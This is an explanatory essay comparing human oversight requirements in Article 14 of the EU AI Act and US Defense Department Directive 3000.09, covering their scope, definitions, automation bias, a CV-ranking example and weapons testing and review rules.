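# Human Oversight Rules in the EU AI Act and US Defense Department Directive 3000.09

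## What the two rules are, whom they bind and when they apply

Human oversight rules set out what people must be able to know, decide or stop when a machine helps make a decision. Two of the most discussed are Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the makers of certain "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The directive's 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

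When a recruiter looks at a ranked list of applicants, or a sailor watches a ship's gun engage incoming missiles, the machine has already done the sorting, often faster than the person could. The rule has to leave the person something real to do. Both texts depend heavily on a word they do not define. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and the Directive requires that the level of human judgment be "appropriate".

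### A product law and a departmental order

The AI Act (formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is binding law in every member state without national legislation. For high-risk systems, it works like the EU's product-safety laws, such as those for lifts and medical devices. Before selling a system, the manufacturer must meet a list of requirements and demonstrate this in a procedure called conformity assessment. The requirements include human oversight, data quality, record-keeping and accuracy. National authorities can fine companies that break the rules and order their systems off the market.

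An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses and covers certain systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, such as software that ranks job applicants. The second applies when the system is a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. An example would be AI that serves as a safety component in a lift. Most AI systems, such as spam filters and film recommenders, meet neither condition, so Article 14 does not apply to them.

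The Act divides duties between two main roles. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. The firm that sells applicant-ranking software is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds and runs its own credit-scoring model is both. Article 14 is mostly about what the provider builds, but the people who oversee the system usually work for the deployer.

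Directive 3000.09 is an order from the Department of Defense to itself. It binds the military services, the combatant commands, the defence agencies and the department's other parts. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Department of Homeland Security are outside it, and weapons makers feel it only through what the department is willing to develop and buy. The Department of Defense text contains no fines and no procedure by which an outsider could complain. (Since September 2025 the department has also used "Department of War" as a secondary name, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a briefing for Congress. Recent documents therefore speak of a Secretary of War.)

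The Defense Department can change its directive without a vote in Congress. A Deputy Secretary of Defense issued it in 2012, and another approved the new edition in 2023. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review if one of four senior officials asks. In that review, three top officials approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary's waiver power does not cover the general requirement that weapons allow appropriate levels of human judgment. A provision of the defence act for 2026, catalogued in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, deals with notification when the department grants a waiver.

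The two texts differ in who can enforce them. A public authority that neither built nor uses the system will enforce Article 14 against providers, whereas a military service's own superiors, who also want the weapon, enforce the directive.

### Weapon categories and "the loop"

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator still has to do, regardless of the technology they use. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without containing any AI.

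A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended, once activated, to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may search for, track and rank targets and time the shot, as long as the operator still chooses what to hit. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous systems are operator-supervised, meaning they are designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These systems still count as autonomous because they select their own targets.

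Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how narrowly the operator has chosen its targets. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A munition that flies to an area and attacks any tank of a given model it finds there is therefore autonomous, even if a person chose the model, the area and the time. A homing missile that a pilot fires at one chosen aircraft can be semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back. For such "fire and forget" weapons, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

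Public debate mostly uses different terms. A human is "in the loop" when the machine cannot act until a person approves, "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" when the machine acts and nobody can intervene. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects soldiers to move "onto the loop rather than in it" as drones do more of the fighting. In the directive's categories, humans are roughly in the loop for semi-autonomous weapons, on it for operator-supervised autonomous weapons and out of it for other autonomous weapons. The match is inexact because a homing missile, for example, has a human in the loop at launch but quite possibly not after that.

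The directive permits autonomous weapons and requires senior review for some of them. It does not contain the phrase "in the loop", so the claim that US policy requires a human in the loop for every strike is wrong, at least under the 2023 text. The EU AI Act does not use "in the loop" as its test either. Article 14 generally requires that people be able to monitor a system, set aside its output and stop it, which is closer to "on the loop". For one kind of biometric identification, it also normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

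Even specialists have trouble with the categories. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, opens with the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS says the directive defines a "lethal autonomous weapon system", but the defined term does not include the word "lethal", and the directive also covers non-lethal force. CSIS also wants the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to weapons, which suggests that CSIS does not think the present wording clearly does.

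### Why they hardly ever govern the same machine

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes any system sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private contractor. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

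Whether the Act applies depends on a system's purpose, because the Act exempts only systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a police force, the Act still covers the police use. If the police later borrow a system built only for the army, the Act applies from then on.

The directive covers only the US Defense Department's weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Neither the directive nor the AI Act covers a French or German army drone. Both would apply to the same product only if it were part of an American weapon and also had a high-risk civilian use in Europe. That is conceivable for a general component such as image-recognition software, but the directive would then apply to the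 component's use in the weapon and the AI Act to its civilian use.

The two rules cover systems used in different conditions and protect different people, so a comparison cannot show which is stricter in any simple sense. The directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries" because a weapon always faces opponents who are trying to make it fail. An applicant-ranking tool seldom does. The AI Act aims to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people a system affects, while the directive aims above all to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target.

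Comparing the two rules can show how two sets of drafters dealt with one problem and which parts of it both left open. Each had to choose between approving a kind of system once, in advance (type approval), and requiring a person to approve every decision (case approval). Both rely mainly on advance requirements for design. Both rules rest on the assumption that a trained person with a clear display and a way to intervene will catch the machine's errors. Experiments on people who check machine output are as relevant to that assumption in an office as in a command post. In both settings, someone has to be able to find out afterwards whether the person assessed the output or approved it without judging it.

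### Dates and pending changes

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts begin to apply at different times. Under the original timetable, Article 14 would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main argument for delay was that the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

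The Omnibus changed the date on which Article 14 applies but not its wording. The European Commission edition, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, none of them in Article 14. As of December 2026, the wording is settled but does not yet bind anyone, so a company does not breach Article 14 by selling a high-risk system that no one could effectively oversee.

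The directive, by contrast, has been in effect for fourteen years, but its wording is now in doubt. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012. The Department of Defense formally changed *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) once, in May 2017, before replacing it on 25 January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published by the department's own news service, played down the replacement. It reported that the core remained unchanged and attributed the update to advances in technology and to changes in the department and the security environment. The trade publication Breaking Defense largely agreed. It reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24, with new paragraphs of ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise on reviews, but found no major new limits on developing autonomous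 weapons.

The directive's next revision may be less mild than the last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum followed a public quarrel over autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive measures in February and March against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

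The memorandum describes the new text only in general terms. The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also for systems that are reliable and controllable. "Controllability" there means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The directive's central phrase about human judgment does not appear in the memorandum, and "human oversight" appears only once, in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The department may still keep the human judgment standard, but the order does not require it to.

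The 90 days from 5 June ended on 3 September 2026, which matches the early-September deadline in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan argued for adjusting the definitions rather than rewriting them. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the department has issued the update or what it may have changed. Until a new text is confirmed, the January 2023 provisions are the ones to work from, but anyone who depends on them should first check the department's directives website for a newer version.

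The speed of the revision worried some people in Congress from the start. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the short deadline raised serious questions about whether anyone had properly analysed the risks to American troops. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and wanted answers by 26 June. CSIS was more positive, calling the instinct to revise regularly correct, provided the department also updates its definition of an autonomous weapon.

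Congress may settle part of the question in the annual defence bill for 2027. The Senate committee's draft would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Today. The directive already contains that standard, but once it was in a statute, the department could no longer remove it by reissuing the directive. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put safeguards into the bill.

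## What Article 14 requires of those who build and use high-risk AI

Article 14 has five paragraphs. The first four apply to every high-risk system, and the fifth adds a two-person check on biometric matches. Although the article is headed "Human oversight", it imposes duties on the provider and almost none on the person who oversees the system.

Other definitions focus on the person doing the oversight. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight of automated decisions as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. An office where nobody monitors the system has no human oversight in this sense, but the system it bought may still comply with Article 14, because the article describes a property of the product.

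### Paragraphs 1 to 3: design, aim and division of labour

Under paragraph 1, people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use, so inspecting it before launch or auditing its results later is not enough. The provider must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", which in practice means screens, alerts and controls that let someone follow what the system is doing and change it. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, observes in its guideline on Article 14 that such interfaces are common in traditional software but usually still at an early stage in AI systems. The guideline came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial programme for companies. It is not binding, but it is one of the few official attempts to turn the article into features that an engineer could build.

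Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from using the system for its intended purpose and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a manager using a tool built for hiring warehouse staff to shortlist accountants. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include rules on data, so a provider cannot make up for poor training data by telling customers to check the output carefully.

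Paragraph 3 describes two kinds of oversight measures, and the provider may use either or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system, when technically feasible, and identifies the second kind for the deployer to carry out. An on-screen warning is an example of the first, and a rule that a second recruiter reads every rejected application is an example of the second. In practice, a provider could hardly leave everything to the deployer, because the deployer's staff can't follow an instruction to override wrong outputs if the software gives them no way to do it.

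The measures must also be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A tool that sorts applications for a recruiter to read needs less oversight than one that sends out rejections by itself, even if both run on the same model. AESIA suggests as a rule of thumb that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding the checks and governance around it should be. Cost is not among the three factors in paragraph 3, though the word "proportionate" in paragraph 4 may still make it relevant.

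The Act's preamble is somewhat more specific than Article 14. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that the measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in limits it cannot override and responds to its human operator. The system should also help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". This calls for more than a stop button, because the overseer also needs some sign of when to use it. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but do not create duties.

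### Paragraph 4: five abilities and the features that provide them

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to monitor the system and understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system.

The provider must give overseers the information and the controls but, on a literal reading of "enabled", does not have to make them use either. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the provider scale each of the five abilities to the system. For example, a stop function is vital in a machine that moves but much less important in software that produces a list once a day.

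It is unclear how far a provider may scale down oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, attribute this to the Act's mix of two legal traditions. Product-safety law measures harm against a baseline of acceptable risk, whereas fundamental rights law uses proportionality to give each person the greatest possible protection. A rights lawyer would ask whether the provider could have done more for wrongly rejected applicants, even if the rejections occurred at a small, known rate that a product-safety lawyer might accept.

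To monitor a system, an overseer needs to see how it is performing now as well as how it performed in testing. AESIA illustrates this with an imaginary system that proposes how much public aid families should get. The officials who grant the aid see, in plain language, how accurate the predictions have been and whether families with similar characteristics get similar results. The technicians see the same information in technical terms.

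A confidence display, which shows how certain the system is about each output, would serve the same purpose, although neither Article 14 nor the Spanish guideline mentions one. It helps only if the figures are accurate. If outputs marked "90% certain" are right only six times in ten, the overseer will trust outputs that should be checked. Showing too much doubt is also a problem. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that providers anxious to comply may flag uncertainty liberally to encourage corrections. If overseers then reject good outputs, the deployer and the people affected will be worse off.

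AESIA suggests three techniques for interpreting the output: giving the overall picture before the detail, adapting the language to the reader, and explaining what would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). In the aid example, a family refused aid would learn the circumstances in which it would have qualified. AESIA addresses that explanation to the family, but it is at least as useful to the official, who can see whether the deciding circumstance should have counted.

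AESIA's most unusual suggestion concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The provider would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In AESIA's second example, an insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. The deployer would run this mode before launch and during training, then analyse how people responded. AESIA confines it to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one. However, people who know they are in a test may pay more attention than they would in normal use.

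To override a system, the overseer needs a control that changes the outcome. Article 14(4) requires only that the overseer be able to set an output aside. AESIA goes further and recommends that in high-risk uses a person normally validate each action before it takes effect, even when the volume is high. It lets the deployer decide how much autonomy to allow and has the provider build the mechanisms for it. It also wants the system to record both what the machine proposed and what the person did, since both entries are needed to work out later how often overseers disagreed with the system.

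A stop function must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", and what is safe depends on what the system was doing. A diabetic patient, for example, still needs insulin after the software is switched off. AESIA therefore pairs its immediate deactivation mechanism with a continuity plan, so that the process the system supports can recover. For an office system, a safe state may mean that cases wait for a person to handle them and no automatic letters go out.

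The Spanish guideline ends with a list of 32 documents that providers and deployers can produce as evidence. Twenty-four of them are requirement documents, technical manuals or interface manuals that restate the Act's other requirements, such as risk management and cybersecurity. The list includes a manual describing the forced error mode but no record of how overseers performed in it, so a company could produce every document without learning whether its overseers catch mistakes.

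### From the provider's instructions to the deployer's staff

Deployers learn about the provider's oversight measures mainly through the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and understandable to deployers. They must give the system's purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy and any foreseeable risks to health, safety or rights. They must also describe the Article 14 oversight measures, including the technical means of interpreting the system's output.

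Some of the other contents of the instructions are conditional. The provider must report how the system performs for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". In hiring, reporting this is probably always appropriate. The provider must supply information that helps explain or interpret the output only "where applicable". The description of the oversight measures is required for every high-risk system, so instructions without it would be incomplete.

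The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. It must assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

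Article 26 does not define any of the four qualities that overseers need. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, reports that the economist Johannes Walter is unsure what the training should contain, although competence and training sound the easiest to show. Judges, he notes, have plenty of training in judging, but there is little research on what would improve their handling of advice from an AI system. Authority is easy to write into a job description, and some companies apparently do no more than that. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns smaller firms that in practice teams point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume that it is enough. Such a chart does not show that the person named has ever reversed an output or would know when to.

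A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists three ways this may happen. The deployer may put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of a system not classified as high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants could therefore take on the design duties of Article 14, probably without having the engineers to fulfil them.

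The Commission's draft covers only classification and is not binding. It does not explain how to meet Article 14, but the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. The European standards bodies are working on a standard that covers human oversight (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025).

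### Example: a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a software firm (the provider) sells a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives each applicant a score. A retail chain (the deployer) buys it to hire store managers.

The tool is high-risk even though recruiters make the final choice. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a nearly identical product, whose users can review and override its recommendations. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because its rankings and scores are a primary input for the decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. A tool that only organises CVs in a database for recruiters to search would not be high-risk, because the Commission regards that as a narrow procedural task.

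The table shows one way the two companies could divide the work. The forced error mode and the record of both rankings come from AESIA, and several other details illustrate broader duties in the Act.

| Matter | What the provider builds or documents | What the retailer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and limits | States which kinds of job and CV it tested the tool on | Keeps to those uses and writes a job description that fits the post |
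| Performance | Reports accuracy, including results for groups such as women and older applicants | Compares its own shortlists with the reported figures |
| Explanation | Shows what raised or lowered a score and what would have changed it | Trains recruiters to question the reasons |
| Override | Lets recruiters open any CV and change its place, and records both rankings | Gives recruiters authority to depart from the list |
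| Automation bias | Supplies a forced error mode with deliberately bad rankings | Runs it before launch and in training |
| Stop | Halts the ranking without losing applications or sending rejections | Keeps a manual procedure ready |

The retailer must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it also uses the tool to rank current employees for internal posts, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

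A good explanation could show a recruiter that an applicant the tool ranked 60th would have come 8th without a two-year gap in her employment. The recruiter could then see that the gap was parental leave and move her up. She would stay 60th if the provider's explanation, the override control or the recruiter's authority to use it were missing.

But the recruiter had to open the CV of the person in 60th place. People can override only the outputs they look at, and a ranking is meant to save recruiters from reading every CV. If the screen shows the "top 5", recruiters can remove a weak candidate from the shortlist but won't see a strong one whom the tool ranked too low. A provider that took the word "effectively" in Article 14 seriously might mix some low-ranked CVs into the recruiter's list, or require the deployer to read a sample of them, though the article names neither measure.

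Figures on group performance also leave room for disagreement about whether a process is fair. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that sets its own fairness threshold, requiring each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the shortlist fails. Drawing on experimental work by Langer and colleagues, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an overseer who sees these numbers may still judge the process fair.

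The overseer might have a point, since with groups this small, interviewing one more woman would bring the ratio to 100%. The provider's threshold is also not the legal test. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that to protect applicants' fundamental rights, the overseer would have to apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. The retailer's recruiter therefore needs to understand the software, the job and some law.

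### Workload, time and incentives

Suppose also that 400 people apply and the retailer gives one recruiter two hours to check the ranking, or 18 seconds per application. Even if the explanations are excellent and the recruiter is well trained, she can't read 400 CVs in that time, so she will probably read the top of the list and approve the ranking.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a maximum number of cases or a minimum time for each. The provider does not know how many applications a customer will receive or how many recruiters it employs. The deployer does know, but Article 26(3) preserves its "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The natural reading of "necessary support" in Article 26(2) seems to include enough time, but a retailer could argue that it gave support by providing a help desk.

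Only the provider's article mentions automation bias, although working conditions also affect how well people check. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload, task complexity, tiredness and accountability among the factors that psychologists associate with over-reliance on machines. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls much of the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers also have to make overseers aware of the bias as far as they control its causes. That is plausible, but awareness would not help the recruiter with 18 seconds per CV. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly divides the influences on oversight into technical design, the individual and the working environment. It also counts self-control and fitting intentions among the conditions for an effective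 overseer, and a software vendor cannot supply either.

Incentives are even harder to regulate. If the retailer measures recruiters by how quickly they fill posts, each override slows them down. If recruiters have to justify each decision to depart from the ranking but never a decision to follow it, following it is safer for them. The retailer can do both while formally giving recruiters the authority to override the ranking.

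The Act offers a way to close part of the gap. Under Article 14(3), a provider can identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and these can include a limit on cases per hour. Once that limit is in the instructions, Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to take measures to follow them. The deployer's freedom to organise its resources concerns how it implements the provider's measures, so it would be a weak excuse for ignoring one. But the firm has a commercial reason to leave the limit out, because it sells its tool on the promise of saving recruiters' time, and a competitor whose manual contains no such limit will look cheaper to run. A harmonised standard that required providers to state a workload would remove that disadvantage, and seems more promising than waiting for a vendor to volunteer one.

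### Whether the possibility of oversight is enough

Critics can object that Article 14 does not require oversight to succeed. It requires that people "can" oversee the system, that the overseers are "enabled" to do so, and that the measures "aim" to reduce risk. A provider could supply an explanation panel, an override button and a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, and say that it had done its part even if no customer ever reversed an output. That claim would be partly fair, since the provider does not hire, pay or supervise the people who oversee the system.

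Laux and Ruschemeier reject this argument as it applies to automation bias. They reply that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so the provider's measures should be judged by whether they are effective. In their view, the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether a warning about over-reliance made overseers aware of it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple duty to notify.

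The reply is persuasive about the product, but it does not establish a guarantee of results. Paragraph 1 requires that a system "can be effectively overseen", which most naturally means that effective oversight must be a real possibility. A provider should be able to show that people with the competence and training described in its instructions, working under the conditions described there, notice and correct serious errors. If test users of the CV tool approve nearly every bad ranking, the design fails, whatever controls it includes. If they perform well and the retailer then allows its own recruiter 18 seconds per applicant, the fault is much more clearly the retailer's. However, Article 26(2) requires the retailer to provide suitable people and support, and does not repeat the word "effectively".

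Even on this reading, the Act does not specify how many errors overseers must catch. No court has set a number either, because Article 14 does not yet apply.

What the person actually did already matters more under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 when the AI Act's provisions on automation bias and on assigning overseers have been met. A retailer whose recruiters could override the ranking, but in practice always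 followed it, might therefore satisfy the AI Act and still have to justify its rejections under the rules on automated decisions.

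## How Directive 3000.09 turns human judgment into requirements

Directive 3000.09 sets its standard for human involvement in paragraph 1.2.a, which requires the military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the appropriate level, but it lists what the military services must do before they use such a weapon. For some weapons, it also requires three senior officials to check the results.

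### The standard and its history

The directive's glossary defines terms as narrow as "state transition matrix", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment". Other parts of the requirement are also open to interpretation. The weapon must "allow" people to exercise judgment, so the requirement, like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, describes a property of the product. It names both commanders and operators without dividing the judgment between them, so an admiral who authorises a mission the night before and a sailor at a console could each supply part of it. "The use of force" can refer to a single shot or a whole operation.

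Unlike Article 14, the directive also places a duty on the people who use the system. Under paragraph 1.2.b, anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire). "Appropriate" is no clearer here, but the law of war and the rules of engagement contain rules that a person can break.

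The phrase about human judgment has not changed since 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the first edition, thinks changing it would have been very significant because it had been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The 2023 edition replaced "shall be designed" with "will be designed", which could look like a weaker obligation. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the change only followed the department's style guide.

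The update that NSPM-11 has ordered may remove the phrase, although the Senate committee's draft would write it into law. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that reduced human judgment.

### Judgment without manual control

The United States explained the standard in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks in Geneva. The paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, between land, sea and air, between kinds of warfare, and even between two functions of the same weapon.

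The paper argues that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate. Its examples are three American defensive systems, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, which can target incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner working by hand. The paper predicts that such situations will become more common as engineers improve autonomous functions. The required level of human involvement in a given task can therefore fall over time without anyone amending the directive.

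The paper also separates judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" if he only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. Conversely, automating basic tasks can give him more time to understand the situation. A person can also lose control briefly and still get the result he would have wanted. The paper's example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the danger has passed.

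The United States wants force to carry out the commander's intention. A commander can express that intention in advance by confining a weapon to an area that is itself a lawful target, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as with artillery. The commander can also set the weapon to search for a signal that civilian objects do not normally emit, such as that of an enemy radar. The commander has already assessed whether the target is lawful and remains responsible for that assessment, so the weapon does not have to make it.

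However, the facts may change after the commander has decided. The paper gives the example of the two sides agreeing to a ceasefire after the authorisation but before the attack. Hitting the authorised target would then count as an unintended engagement. The longer a weapon operates alone, the more its use depends on a judgment about circumstances that may no longer exist.

The remark about reflexive approval implies a stricter standard than much of the public debate uses. A person who approves every strike is in the loop but, by the department's own account, may be exercising almost no judgment. This is a serious problem for software that recommends targets, much of which may fall outside the directive.

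### Requirements for every weapon

The requirements for testing, time and area limits, interfaces, training and legal review apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including those that need no senior review.

The services must test the hardware and software, and then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents who take countermeasures. A seeker that recognises every tank on a test range might fail once the enemy puts out decoys. Testers must also look for behaviour that the designers did not anticipate. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After later changes, they must test again to show that critical safety features still work. Scharre points out that these duties now apply however the department buys the weapon, including through routes that the Secretary's office normally supervises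 little.

The directive is less clear about how good the results must be. The 2012 version required measures that would "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It may also be more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure how a weapon will behave against tactics an enemy has not yet used. A new definition of failure makes clear that the Defense Department does not expect zero errors. The services must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

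Weapons must also complete their engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get new input from an operator before continuing. For example, a drone sent to attack radars in one valley for an hour should not move into the next valley or keep attacking after the hour ends. If it reaches either limit while jamming has cut its link to the operator, it cannot get new input and must stop.

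The 2012 edition limited only time, while the later edition also limits area. Scharre reads the new limit to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". This is probably the most concrete constraint in the directive, but the directive sets no maximum time or area. If a commander intends a weapon to search a whole sea for three days, a weapon that does so stays within the limits.

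The interface must be understandable to trained operators. It should show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning system functions on and off. The services must also use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain. Scharre connects this new requirement to deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, whose workings are often opaque. The relevant personnel could be engineers at a test centre, so the operator may not get an explanation.

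A procedure for switching off a function does not guarantee that someone can recall a weapon already in flight. Only operator-supervised autonomous weapons have to let an operator break off an engagement. The directive also incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. It is not obvious how a missile that nobody can recall would satisfy this principle. The department could perhaps argue that the principle means withdrawing a faulty type of missile from service.

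The military services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The training covers what the system can do and the doctrine, tactics and procedures for using it. The services must review the training periodically so that both operators and commanders understand the system's limits under realistic conditions. In Geneva, the United States supported this approach by citing studies of accidents, including cases in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The studies found that failures can often result from operator error and that better training could prevent some of them. However, certification only shows that operators have completed the training, and a fully certified crew could still approve whatever appears on the screen.

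Finally, lawyers must review whether each weapon the department plans to acquire or modify is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. This review covers the weapon and its intended use, so commanders must still decide whether each particular attack is lawful.

### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons need two further approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operational use. Formal development begins at "Milestone B", a fixed decision point in the Pentagon's buying process, for major programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. Research, prototyping and experiments need neither approval. But if the military uses a prototype operationally, it counts as fielded and needs the second approval, even if it is labelled experimental.

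| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design has what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate judgment in the planned use | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, interface, doctrine, procedures and training allow appropriate judgment |
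| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits | No separate item |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No separate item |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
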